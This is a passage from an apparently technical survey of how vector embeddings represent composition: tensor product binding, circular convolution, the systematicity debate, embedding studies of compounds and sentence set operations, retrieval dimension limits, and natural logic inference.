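where f ⊗ r is the table of all products of a number from f and a number from r. Let biter = (1, 1) and bitten = (1, −1), and take the same vectors for "dog" and "man" as before.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog ⊗ biter | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| man ⊗ bitten | 1, −1 | 4, −4 |
| Sum: "dog bites man" | 5, 3 | 5, −3 |
| "man bites dog" | 5, −3 | 5, 3 |

We can find who did the biting in "dog bites man" by multiplying each row by the biter vector, adding the products, and dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector. Row 1 gives (5 + 3)/2 = 4 and row 2 gives (5 − 3)/2 = 1, which makes (4, 1), the dog. The same steps with the bitten vector give (5 − 3)/2 = 1 and (5 + 3)/2 = 4, which makes (1, 4), the man. In van Gelder's terms this is functional composition, because a general procedure recovers both vectors even though neither appears in the sum.

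The query is this simple because the two role vectors are at right angles. If they weren't, recovery would still work with adjusted query vectors, as long as no role vector was a weighted sum of the others. That condition allows only two roles when each role vector has two numbers, so including "bites" would require a third role and a third number in each row.

Role vectors at right angles also have a less obvious drawback. The dot product of f₁ ⊗ r₁ and f₂ ⊗ r₂ is (f₁ · f₂)(r₁ · r₂), so a dog that bites and a dog that gets bitten have a similarity of zero. The cosine of 0.47 between the two sentences above comes entirely from the similarity between "dog" and "man". If the vectors for those words were also at right angles, the cosine would be zero, even though the sentences involve the same participants. Role vectors that partly overlap avoid this.

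Binding doesn't capture how "fake" changes the meaning of "gun". The sum of fake ⊗ modifier and gun ⊗ noun keeps both words and their order, but querying it for the noun returns the complete vector for "gun", including the information that guns fire. Like a parse tree, the sum records how the words fit together, and another operation has to work out what the phrase means.

Nested phrases quickly make the tables large. In Smolensky's scheme for binary trees, the role of a deeper position is a tensor product of basic roles. With 300 numbers per word and two per basic role, a word five levels down needs 300 × 2⁵ = 9,600 numbers, and a word ten levels down needs more than 300,000.

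Tony Plate proposed a compressed version in the 1990s. Instead of keeping the whole table of products of u and v, circular convolution adds up the entries along each diagonal, continuing at the opposite edge of the table when the diagonal reaches the end:

pᵢ = Σⱼ uⱼ vᵢ₋ⱼ

The circular convolution of (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1) is (5, 6, 1). If a word and a role have 1,000 numbers each, their tensor product has a million, while their convolution has only 1,000. Adding many such convolutions together still gives 1,000 numbers. Convolution gives the same result in either order, so role vectors are still needed to tell the biter from the bitten.

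A related operation, circular correlation, undoes the convolution only approximately, and it depends on vectors whose entries are random, with mean 0 and variance 1/n for n entries. The result is then the right word's vector plus a random noise vector of about the same length, and every further pair in the sum adds another noise vector of that length. For a sum of k pairs, the cosine between the result and the right word is therefore about 1/√(k + 1), which is 0.71 for one pair, 0.58 for two and 0.30 for ten.

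Two unrelated random vectors of 1,000 numbers typically have a cosine only about 0.03 above or below zero. A program can therefore remove the noise by comparing the noisy result with the vector for every word in its vocabulary and choosing the nearest. This works less well for embeddings, which aren't random. "Dog" and "puppy" have similar vectors by design, so a modest amount of noise can make the program choose one instead of the other.

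### The argument from systematicity

Smolensky's work was partly an answer to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks cannot be the basis of an alternative theory of the mind. Their argument has three premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Nobody who can understand "John loves Mary" is unable to understand "Mary loves John".
2. Systematicity needs structured symbols. If people understand the first sentence by combining separate symbols for John, loving and Mary according to a rule, then they already have everything they need for the second. Without such parts, it would be a coincidence that the two abilities always occur together.
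3. Vectors either lack this structure or merely implement it. A network without structured symbols can't explain systematicity. A network with them is a description of the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs, and the symbols do the explaining.

Smolensky rejects the choice in the third premise. A tensor product representation has structure, since both sentences about biting are built from the same vector for "dog" and the same two roles. But the operations on it don't work through the symbols one by one. In the example above, a program can swap the biter and the bitten by changing the sign of the second number in each row, without extracting the dog or the man. Smolensky proves that a single matrix multiplication can perform any of a large class of operations on trees, built from steps like joining two branches or taking one out. He concludes that such a network computes symbolic functions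 without any symbolic algorithm that describes the steps in between.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product are not actually present in it, so they can't explain anything. The written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John", which can have effects, but no part of the table is the vector for "dog". They also argued that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic. Someone could just as well build a network that can represent "dog bites man" but not "man bites dog", so the theory doesn't explain why people who can represent one can always represent the other.

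The objection about missing parts depends on a strict view of what counts as a cause. Changing the vector for "dog" would predictably change the result of every later query and matrix multiplication, and many people would say that the part therefore affects the outcome. The other objection is stronger, but it applies to symbols too. A grammar can easily allow "John" as a subject but never as an object, so a theory based on symbols also has to assume the right kind of rules to explain systematicity.

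The second premise is also questionable, because it requires a word to contribute the same thing wherever it occurs. Mitchell and Lapata object that someone who is a good neighbour and a lawyer isn't necessarily a good lawyer. What "good" contributes depends on the noun, and so does what "fake" removes.

### Additive composition in current embeddings

Modern embedding models receive a whole phrase and can take word order into account, but simple functions of the separate words' embeddings may still predict the phrase's embedding. To test this, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, applied the agreement test to 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore" and "hamstring". They embedded each compound and its two parts separately, then used six functions to predict the compound's embedding from those of its parts.

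The baseline is the distribution of cosines between 1,000 random pairs of compounds. The last column of the table shows how much the distribution of cosines for addition differs from this baseline, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Embedding model | Cosine: addition | Cosine: multiplication | Cosine: ridge regression | Addition compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | −0.038 | 0.922 | 0.824 |
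| Mistral | 0.854 | −0.042 | 0.914 | 0.829 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.001 | 0.767 | 0.819 |
| BERT | 0.891 | −0.610 | 0.932 | 0.289 |

Addition gets its highest cosine with BERT, a language model from 2018, but random pairs of BERT embeddings are also very similar, so the high cosine means little. The cosine is much lower for OpenAI's model but well above that of random pairs. Multiplication fails for every model, as one would expect for learned vectors whose individual entries have no meaning of their own.

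Ridge regression fits the general form Au + Bv, so it can treat the first and second words differently. It did best, but Nagar and colleagues describe separate training and test compounds only for a small neural network they also tried, so part of the regression's lead may come from being tested on the same compounds it was fitted to.

Plain addition gives "houseboat" and "boathouse" the same vector. The study did not compare reversed compounds, so its good results for addition don't show that word order is unimportant. Fitting a separate weight for each word hardly helped. For Google's embeddings, the best weights were 4.07 and 2.99, and they raised the cosine only from 0.852 to 0.854. With these weights, the vectors for the two orders would have a cosine of 0.95 even if the two words' vectors were at right angles.

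The random baseline is also easy to beat. "Bookstore" is surely closer to "store" than to "turtleneck", so a function that ignored "book" might do well too. Nagar and colleagues found better evidence that both words contribute in another test, which used phrases like "red ball" and included the single words for comparison. In Google's and Mistral's embeddings, the sum of "red" and "ball" was closer to "red ball" than either word alone was, and only slightly further away than "red-colored ball".

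These phrases came from a set of 625 that combined 25 adjectives of colour, material, size or shape with 25 nouns. Addition reached an average cosine of 0.921 on the whole set with Google's embeddings. None of the adjectives is like "fake", but the set includes phrases such as "rubber fish", and a rubber fish is arguably not a fish. The average doesn't show how addition handled those phrases. Nagar and colleagues also mention a 2022 study by Danilo Carvalho and others, who found that language models were especially inconsistent with adjectives that don't simply add a property to the noun.

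Some compounds, like "hotdog", have meanings that their parts don't predict. If embeddings reflect this, addition should do worse on them. In the three newer models, addition's accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.28 with people's ratings of how predictable each compound's meaning is. This is the expected direction, but the correlation is weak, so a high cosine for a given compound is only weak evidence that its meaning follows from its parts.

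Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, asked whether addition can predict combinations not used in fitting. They used 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre". For each of the 90 label combinations in the data, Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all requests with that combination.

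They then left out one combination at a time. From the other 89, they estimated one vector for each concept, so that the sum of each combination's concept vectors came as close as possible to its average. They added the vectors for the missing combination's concepts to get a prediction for it. For comparison, they repeated the procedure 100 times with the labels shuffled among the embeddings.

| Embeddings | Cosine: real labels | Cosine: shuffled | Among five nearest: real labels | Among five nearest: shuffled |
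|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI (small) | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% | 5% |

The last two columns show how often the correct average was among the five nearest to the prediction. Addition clearly generalises to new combinations of concepts, but the correct average is still outside the nearest five in more than 40 percent of cases. The task is also limited, because the labels have no order and show that a request mentions a place but not which one. Averaging removes most of what distinguishes one request from another, so the study shows that topics can be combined by addition but does not establish whether the meanings of individual sentences can.

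The two studies differ on where additive structure comes from. Nagar and colleagues made up 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough", and addition predicted their embeddings as well as those of real compounds. For Mistral, the cosines were 0.862 for the made-up compounds and 0.854 for the real ones. They concluded that the structure comes from the models' architecture and not from their training. This doesn't follow, since a trained model can apply what it has learned to new words. The model also splits unknown words into pieces, so it may read "zoodough" as "zoo" and "dough".

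Guo and colleagues have more direct evidence, from versions of BERT saved at different points in training. Training seems to spread the embeddings out more than it improves the ranking of the correct combination. Real and shuffled labels gave almost the same cosine before training, 0.9884 and 0.9882, but 0.879 and 0.772 after 20,000 steps. This wider gap suggests that training creates the structure, yet the untrained model already had the correct combination among the five nearest 44 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent after two million steps. Chance would give about 6 percent. Even a random network probably gives similar vectors to texts that share words, and requests with the same labels often share words.

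Guo and colleagues also report that additive structure in SBERT drops sharply at the last layer, where the cosine falls from 0.941 to 0.776. With shuffled labels, the cosine falls further, from 0.827 to 0.487, so the advantage of the real labels grows. The share of correct combinations among the five nearest falls only slightly, from 62 to 59 percent.

### How language models might encode relations

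A text embedding has to fit everything into one vector, but a language model has an activation for every token and can store relations between them. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) review how a model might store these relations. They stress that many of their arguments are conjectures about idealised networks.

One candidate is the form Ax + By. An attention head multiplies whatever it copies by a matrix, so a simple layer could turn the activation tᵢ at one token into

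tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

Here A tᵢ₋₁ describes the previous token. If A behaves like a random rotation in a space with many dimensions, the vector for "dog" is nearly at right angles to A times that vector, so later layers can tell the current word from the one before it. Real attention only approximates this, because its matrices pass on only some directions and aren't guaranteed to keep the two vectors apart.

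If models work this way, one concept has several vectors, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A researcher who searches an activation for the direction "dog" will miss a dog that the model has stored as "A dog". Changing a model's behaviour also becomes harder. If a model represents toxic content with one vector for the current word and another for the previous word, either may be enough to detect toxicity, but removing only one could leave the model's next word almost unchanged.

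A model could also bind words by reference. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found evidence that some language models attach something like an identification number to tokens. A certain matrix extracts this identifier from an activation, and two tokens belong together if their identifiers are nearly equal. These identifiers may be arbitrary, so a single activation would not reveal what its token is bound to.

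The evidence for Smolensky's tensor products in trained networks is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite one study that found signs of them in recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and another that found little trace of them in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. There is firmer evidence that BERT keeps grammatical structure in the relations between its activations. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning showed in 2019 that, after a suitable matrix multiplication, the squared distance between the activations of two words approximates the number of steps between the words in the sentence's parse tree. Averaging the activations into one embedding discards these distances.

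## Union, overlap and difference of sentences

*SOFSAT* (2018), a position paper by Karmaker Santu, Geigle and colleagues, proposes three operations for comparing texts, such as two reports of the same event, and names them after set operations. TextUnion combines the information in two texts, TextIntersect keeps what they share, and TextDifference keeps what is only in the first. The paper reports no experiments.

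The goal was a small programming language for text, in which users could chain these operations. If A, B and C are articles from three news agencies, A − (B ∪ C) should give the claims that only the first agency made, which might reveal its bias. If four reviewers comment on a paper, the union of the overlaps between each pair of reviews should give every concern that at least two reviewers raised.

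Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*, illustrate the operations with two sentences about a walk:

| Text | Sentence |
|---|---|
| A | Emma enjoyed her walk in the park and took many photographs. |
| B | Emma walked in the park and admired the blooming flowers. |
| Overlap | Emma walked in the park |
| A − B | Emma enjoyed her walk and took many photographs |
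| B − A | Emma admired the blooming flowers in the park |

For the union, they give a sentence in which Emma "admired the blooming flowers and took a lot of photographs" while enjoying the walk.

### The Emma sentences and the laws of sets

If we treat each sentence as a set, the obvious elements are its separate claims. A contains three claims: Emma walked in the park, she enjoyed the walk, and she took many photographs. B contains two: she walked in the park, and she admired the blooming flowers. We can then use entailment to check whether the published sentences obey the laws of sets.

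| Law | Emma sentences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both contain A ∩ B | Both entail that Emma walked in the park | Holds |
| A ∪ B contains A and B | The union entails both sentences | Holds |
| A ∪ B contains nothing else | The union adds that she took the photographs during the walk | Fails, strictly |
| (A − B) ∪ (A ∩ B) = A | The difference and the overlap together give back A | Holds, if there was only one walk |
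| (A − B) ∩ B is empty | A − B and B both entail that Emma went for a walk | Fails |

The union also requires that both sentences describe the same walk. If A describes Monday and B describes Tuesday, the published union is wrong because it merges two walks into one. In set theory, it is always settled whether two elements are the same, but with sentences someone has to decide whether "her walk" in one and "walked" in the other refer to the same event, and the sentences may not contain enough information to tell.

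The difference breaks the last law because nobody can enjoy a walk without walking. The difference in the other direction leaves out the walk but keeps the park, which A also mentions, so neither result is a set difference.

A true set difference is easy to get if we represent each text as a set of keywords instead of sentences. This is the simplest version that Karmaker Santu and colleagues consider, and it obeys every set law exactly. If we ignore word endings and small words like "the", A − B is {enjoy, take, many, photograph}. But a reader can't tell from these keywords who enjoyed what. To turn them back into a sentence, we have to put back Emma and the walk, which are both in B.

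A readable remainder therefore needs some of the shared content. Verbs need subjects and often objects, so even "Emma took many photographs" repeats the name. Some claims also depend on others, as enjoying the walk depends on there having been one. A writer can mention the walk without claiming that it happened by writing "If Emma walked in the park, she enjoyed it and took many photographs." This sentence alone doesn't entail that Emma walked, and adding the overlap to it gives back all of A. But it is a strange way to state what is new in A, and it no longer entails that Emma took any photographs.

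The repeated content does little harm in a single comparison, since a reader can see that the walk is only background. It matters more when users chain operations. Karmaker Santu and colleagues suggest subtracting each student's first version of an essay from the second, then taking the overlap of these differences to find what students commonly add when they revise. If every difference repeats the essay's topic to stay readable, the overlap will include the topic, even though no student added it.

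### Six criteria for sentence embeddings

Bansal and colleagues asked whether sentence embeddings reflect these operations. They mostly did not calculate with vectors. Instead, they took a finished overlap, difference or union, embedded it along with the two inputs, and checked its position relative to them. Several of their criteria use the plane through the embeddings of A and B, onto which they project the third embedding. In plain words, the criteria are:

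1. The overlap is at least as similar to A, and to B, as A and B are to each other.
2. The projection of the overlap lies between A and B.
3. The difference A − B is more similar to A than to B, and B is more similar to A than to the difference.
4. Subtracting the embedding of B from that of A gives a vector more similar to the embedding of the difference than to that of B.
5. The projection of the difference lies close to A.
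6. The projection of the union lies close to whichever input has the longer vector, or between the two if their lengths are similar.

To get enough examples, the researchers took three consecutive sentences, P, Q and R, from a news article. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022, fuse P with Q and Q with R. Each fused sentence served as the union of its two sources, and Q served as the overlap of the two fused sentences. For difference, removing P from the fusion of P and Q was supposed to leave Q. Variations on this scheme gave 37,292 overlaps, 79,824 differences and 74,582 unions, or about 192,000 samples.

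Bansal and colleagues tested 16 encoders. Seven were what they call classical models, including two versions of SBERT, a model trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The other nine came from large language models. For eight of these, they averaged the activations in the last layer, and for GPT-3 they used a separate embedding model from OpenAI.

SBERT met the criteria most consistently. The table shows seven of the encoders. Its second column gives the average cosine between B and the difference sentence, which should have little in common. The other columns give the percentage of samples that met a criterion, averaged over many minimum gaps in similarity.

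| Encoder | Cosine of B and the difference | Criterion 1 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT-mini | 0.18 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 76.1 |
| SBERT-L | 0.22 | 28.7 | 33.0 | 74.8 |
| USE | 0.17 | 28.1 | 31.9 | 74.0 |
| SimCSE | 0.42 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 69.6 |
| OLMo | 0.57 | 25.2 | 20.1 | 62.2 |
| GPT-3 | 0.79 | 25.2 | 16.5 | 56.2 |
| RoBERTa | 0.97 | 24.0 | 12.3 | 42.8 |

Because of the averaging, a score of 29 doesn't mean that 29 percent of the overlaps were more similar to both inputs than the inputs were to each other. SBERT's 29 on the first criterion is also only a small improvement on the 24 scored by RoBERTa, which gives nearly all sentences almost the same vector.

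The averaging also favours encoders whose cosines vary widely. Bansal and colleagues set the range of required gaps from the smallest and largest gaps across all the encoders. GPT-3's embeddings have cosines of about 0.79 even for sentences with little in common, so the gaps between them cannot be large. On average, every encoder's gaps went in the right direction, with the difference closer to A than to B, so the low scores on the third criterion show that the gaps were small by a common standard.

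Bansal and colleagues suggest that the classical encoders did better because their developers trained them only to produce embeddings, while language models learn to predict the next word. RoBERTa's results fit this explanation. It counts as a classical model but had no training on sentence similarity, and it came last on the third and fourth criteria.

The encoders met the projection criteria almost perfectly. With GPT-3, the overlap's projection fell between A and B in 99.79 percent of samples, and the other encoders gave similar results. But this test is easy to pass. Let p and q be the cosines of a third sentence with A and B, and let c be the cosine between A and B. The projection lies between A and B whenever p > qc and q > pc. If p and q are equal and positive, both conditions hold for any c below 1, so any sentence about equally similar to A and B passes, whether or not it states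 what they share.

The union also fell between A and B for every encoder, because the input vectors had similar lengths. The overlap and the union therefore lie in the same region of this plane, although the overlap keeps only the shared claims and the union keeps all of them. If an encoder places both there, an operation that returns the midpoint of two embeddings could be mistaken for either.

The fourth criterion, the only one that uses arithmetic, checks whether the result is more similar to A − B than B is, and B is almost certain to be less similar. If A and B have length 1, the dot product of A − B with B is c − 1, where c is the cosine of A and B, so it is never positive. An unrelated sentence at right angles to both inputs has a cosine of 0 with A − B, so it would also pass unless the required gap were large. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how well the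 criteria distinguish between encoders.

Representing a set by a single vector may be part of the problem. Ishibashi (2023), in *Semantic Operations on an Embedding Space*, instead represents a set of words by a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, which contains all weighted sums of the words' vectors. The intersection of two sets is the part their subspaces share. "Orange", for example, should belong to the intersection of colours and fruits. The union is the smallest subspace that contains both subspaces, so it can't be confused with the intersection. Ishibashi also treated sentences as sets of words and reports better results on sentence similarity.

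This method, which borrows from quantum logic, breaks a different law, the distributive law. For ordinary sets, A ∩ (B ∪ C) equals (A ∩ B) ∪ (A ∩ C). Let A, B and C be three different lines through the origin in one plane. Under this method, the union of B and C is the whole plane, so the left side is A. But A meets B and C only at the origin, so the right side is the origin.

### Samples written by one model and filtered by others

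The results also depend on whether the samples are correct. Bansal and colleagues had people with several years of research experience in language processing rate 400 samples of each operation from 0 to 4, where 2 meant satisfactory. The mean rating was 2.77, and each operation averaged above 2.5. Unions scored highest, at about 3.0.

One of the unions with the lowest rating is fluent but wrong. In the first input, Germany had qualified for a football tournament. The second is about England's under-21 team, which beat Belgium 4–0 at the Riverside Stadium in 2012. In GPT-3.5's fused sentence, Germany is the winner.

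A more general problem is that GPT-3.5 was instructed to fuse two sentences into half their combined number of words, so it usually had to leave something out. In a sample about funding for veterans' care, the supposed overlap mentions both that Congress sent the legislation to the president and that the funding matched the levels the president had requested. One input doesn't mention the requested levels and the other doesn't mention sending anything to the president, so neither entails the overlap, and it can't be their intersection. A good encoder should register the missing details, but the first criterion may penalise it for doing so.

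Bansal and colleagues also filtered the difference samples to make sure that neighbouring sentences had little in common. They embedded the sentences with several encoders and kept only pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.25. In many samples, the two sentences of such a pair then became B and the difference, which should be dissimilar under the third criterion. The filter had therefore already removed many of the cases in which an encoder could fail.

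The filter probably also helped some encoders more than others. Of the 16, only the two SBERT models and USE had an average cosine below 0.25 between B and the difference, and these three scored best. The filter is very unlikely to have relied on GPT-3's embeddings, because a limit of 0.25 would have removed nearly all the samples. SBERT's lead on the third and fourth criteria may therefore come partly from samples chosen with SBERT or similar encoders. The first criterion, which used unfiltered samples, gives the same ranking but with much smaller gaps.

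### InterSent: operations trained together with the embeddings

In *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Spaces*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained embeddings to support these operations, instead of testing whether existing embeddings already did. In their system, InterSent, an encoder turns each sentence into one vector. A small two-layer network, called an operator, takes the vectors of two sentences and returns a new vector. A decoder then writes a sentence from that new vector alone.

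The system has one operator for fusion, which corresponds to union, another for difference, and a third that compresses a sentence into a shorter one. All three share the same encoder and decoder, so the system can't learn a separate way of writing for each task. The fusion operator is meant to pass the agreement test, with fusion as f and the operator as g.

InterSent learns from pairs of sentences whose correct fusion is known, and training minimises two losses. The contrastive loss is low when the operator's output is closer to the embedding of the correct fusion than to those of the other answers in the same batch. The generative loss is low when the decoder gives a high probability to each word of the correct fusion. Huang and colleagues multiplied the generative loss by 0.01 before adding the two, because the contrastive loss settled much faster.

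Both losses were necessary. Training with only the generative loss improved the decoded sentences slightly, but lowered the average correlation between cosines and people's similarity ratings from 77.2 to 64.1 out of 100. Training with only the contrastive loss gave a correlation of 78.3, but the decoder did not learn to write sentences from the vectors.

Huang and colleagues scored the decoded sentences with three versions of ROUGE, a measure that compares an output with a reference answer on a scale up to 100. On ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, InterSent scored 88.7 on fusion, against 73.4 for DeCLUTR, the best earlier encoder. On difference, it scored 73.0 against 56.1. These gains came with slightly lower performance on similarity, where InterSent reached an average correlation of 77.2, compared with 78.9 for an encoder trained on the same data with a contrastive loss alone.

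The comparison was unequal because Huang and colleagues froze each earlier encoder and trained only new operators and a new decoder for it, while InterSent's encoder could adapt to the task. The results show that existing embeddings lack some of the information these operations need, or at least hold it in a form that a small network can't easily use. The comparison didn't test whether InterSent's encoder would still do better if the others could adapt too.

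In another experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the fusion operator with plain addition and the difference operator with plain subtraction, and trained the rest of the system with them. They used ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference:

| Operator | Fusion | Difference | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 59.0 | 62.3 | 77.5 |
| Small networks | 82.2 | 64.3 | 77.2 |

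Addition did much worse than the network on fusion, while subtraction nearly matched it on difference. This may be because addition ignores the order of its inputs, so the decoder gets no information about which sentence comes first, whereas swapping the inputs to subtraction changes the result.

The difference task was also easier than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues defined difference only for cases where the first sentence contains all the information in the second. In those cases, taking the difference undoes a fusion. The Emma sentences don't qualify because each contains something the other lacks.

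Even in this simple case, the remainder can depend on the removed content for its meaning. In one InterSent example, the first sentence is about a dictionary whose first edition appeared in 1940 and later went out of print, and the second contains only the fact about 1940. The output is "However, it soon became out of print in 1958." The pronoun avoids repeating the shared content, but a reader who sees only this sentence can't tell what went out of print.

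ROUGE can also give a high score to an output with the wrong meaning. "Man bites dog" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score against "dog bites man". A less extreme case appears among Huang and colleagues' examples. They fused a sentence about people who wanted to do more than straight news with "They hired comedians who were talented vocalists", then subtracted the first sentence. This should have returned the sentence about the comedians, but the decoder wrote "They wanted to hire talented comedians who were more vocal." Five of the seven words in the correct answer appear in the output, but the output doesn't imply that anyone was hired, and it describes the comedians as outspoken rather than as talented singers.

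Huang and colleagues nevertheless cite this example as evidence that fusion and difference are inverse operations, and the decoder may have caused part of the error.

### Retrieving combinations of documents with one vector

Search requests can also involve set operations. QUEST, a dataset for testing search systems, includes requests such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", where the correct answer is the union of two sets of books. A system based on embeddings turns the request into one vector and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with it. To return the right set, the request's vector must have higher dot products with the documents in that set than with all the others, however unusual the combination.

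Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, showed that the number of dimensions limits which combinations are possible. Suppose that there are n documents, that every set of k of them should be the answer to some request, and that each correct document must score at least 2γ higher than each incorrect one. If all vectors have length 1, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

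d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof uses the fact that requests for different sets need clearly different vectors. Take two such requests, one document that only the first should return, and one that only the second should return. The first request must score the first document higher by 2γ, and the second must score it lower by 2γ. This is possible only if the two request vectors are at least 2γ apart. We can therefore draw a ball of radius γ around every request vector without any of them overlapping. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, so comparing volumes shows that there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them.

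With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions to retrieve every possible pair of documents, at least 425 to retrieve every possible set of 100, and at least 3,296 to retrieve every possible set of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and most of those used for web search have fewer than 1,000.

Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a dataset of requests such as "who likes apples?" and documents that each list what a person likes. Each request has two correct documents, and the requests cover nearly all pairs of 46 documents. In a collection of 50,000 documents that included these 46, the embedding models struggled to include even 20 percent of the correct documents in their first 100 results. When searching only the 46 documents, the best embedding model found fewer than 60 percent of the correct ones in its first two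 results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read all 46 documents and 1,000 requests as text and answered every request correctly.

The dimension limit can't explain these failures on the small collection. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the correct answers, without using any text, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents, while the embedding models that failed had up to 4,096.

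The limit also depends strongly on the required gap in scores. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, point out that if any gap will do, sets of k documents need only 2k + 1 dimensions, or five for pairs, however many documents there are. But for 46 documents, the construction they analyse guarantees a gap of only about one hundred-millionth, which ordinary rounding could easily wipe out. They prove that the largest possible gap requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents in the collection. The size of the collection therefore matters much less than the size of the sets, which helps explain how vectors of about 1,000 numbers can serve collections of billions of documents.

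Later work attributes more of these failures to learning. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (2026) reports that embedding models often perform far below what their document vectors would allow, on both realistic benchmarks and LIMIT. The paper also proves that finding a good encoder for requests can be hard for a broad class of algorithms that learn from averages over the data, even when suitable vectors exist.

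One alternative is to keep several vectors per text, often one for each token. Such models do better on LIMIT but store more numbers. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier studies left open whether one long vector with as many numbers would do as well. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves an exponential gap between the two designs for one family of retrieval tasks and introduces ANDOR, a set of shopping requests with the same logical structure. Five dimensions are enough for ANDOR in principle, but existing single-vector models do poorly on it, and multi-vector models do considerably better.

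## Negation and entailment by rules on text

Entailment can be used to check sentences, as with Emma's walk above, but it can also determine which changes to a sentence are allowed. Natural logic uses it this way, deriving conclusions by applying rules directly to text. It edits an ordinary sentence one word or phrase at a time, without translating it into formulas.

The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term "natural logic" in 1970. Repplinger (2017) explains in *Understanding Generalization* that current versions extend a calculus that Johan van Benthem and Víctor Sánchez Valencia set out in 1991. In 2007, Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning of Stanford University were the first to use a computational model of natural logic to judge whether one text follows from another. They wanted a middle way between loose text comparison, which often misses the logic, and theorem provers, which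 are precise but fail on much ordinary text.

### Upward and downward contexts

"Every dog barked" entails "Every poodle barked", but "Some dog barked" doesn't entail "Some poodle barked", because the dog that barked may have been a beagle. Both edits replace "dog" with "poodle", so the difference must come from the rest of the sentence.

"Every dog barked" means that the set of dogs is inside the set of things that barked. Poodles are dogs, so the sentence entails "Every poodle barked". "Some dog barked" requires only that the two sets overlap, and the overlap may contain no poodles, so it does not entail "Some poodle barked". It does entail "Some animal barked", because every dog is an animal.

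A position in a sentence is an upward context if the sentence entails every version with a more general word there, and a downward context if it entails every version with a more specific word there. "Every" makes its noun a downward context and its verb phrase an upward one, so "Every dog barked loudly" entails "Every dog barked". "No" makes both downward. In Repplinger's example, "No European sings" entails both "No German sings" and "No European sings loudly". Some contexts are neither upward nor downward. For example, "Exactly two dogs barked" doesn't entail "Exactly two poodles barked" or "Exactly two animals barked".

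Two reversals cancel out. In "Not every poodle barked", "not" and "every" each reverse the direction of entailment for the noun, so the noun is in an upward context. The sentence therefore entails "Not every dog barked".

### Seven relations and a derivation

These rules cover only more general and more specific words. MacCartney and Manning's next paper, *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference* (2008), added words that exclude each other, like "cat" and "dog", and verbs like "fail to", which affect whether what follows them is true. The extended system uses seven relations. Repplinger lists them with definitions in terms of sets:

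| Relation of X to Y | Example | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | X and Y are the same set |
| Forward entailment | crow, bird | X is a smaller set inside Y |
| Reverse entailment | bird, crow | Y is a smaller set inside X |
| Negation | able, unable | No overlap, and together they cover everything |
| Alternation | cat, dog | No overlap, but some things are in neither |
| Cover | animal, non-dog | They overlap, and together they cover everything |
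| Independence | hungry, hippo | All other cases |

The same definitions work for sentences if each set contains the possible situations in which a sentence is true. Two sentences in the relation of negation can't both be true or both be false. Two sentences in alternation can't both be true, but they can both be false.

*An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) describes a procedure that turns a premise into a hypothesis by a sequence of edits. For each edit, the procedure finds the relation between the old and new words, then works out what that relation becomes for the whole sentence, a step called projection. It then joins the projected relations to get the relation between the premise and the hypothesis.

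For example, let the premise be "Every dog barked loudly" and the hypothesis "Not every poodle barked".

| Edit | New sentence | Relation of the words | Projected relation | Joined with earlier edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "dog" with "poodle" | Every poodle barked loudly | Reverse entailment | Forward entailment | Forward entailment |
| Delete "loudly" | Every poodle barked | Forward entailment | Forward entailment | Forward entailment |
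| Insert "not" | Not every poodle barked | Negation | Negation | Alternation |

"Dog" is more general than "poodle", which is reverse entailment, but the noun after "every" is in a downward context, so projection turns this into forward entailment. The verb phrase is in an upward context, so deleting "loudly" remains forward entailment. The premise therefore entails "Every poodle barked". The last edit produces its exact negation, so the premise and the hypothesis can't both be true. They can both be false, if every poodle barked but a beagle stayed quiet. Their relation is therefore alternation, and the program reports a contradiction.

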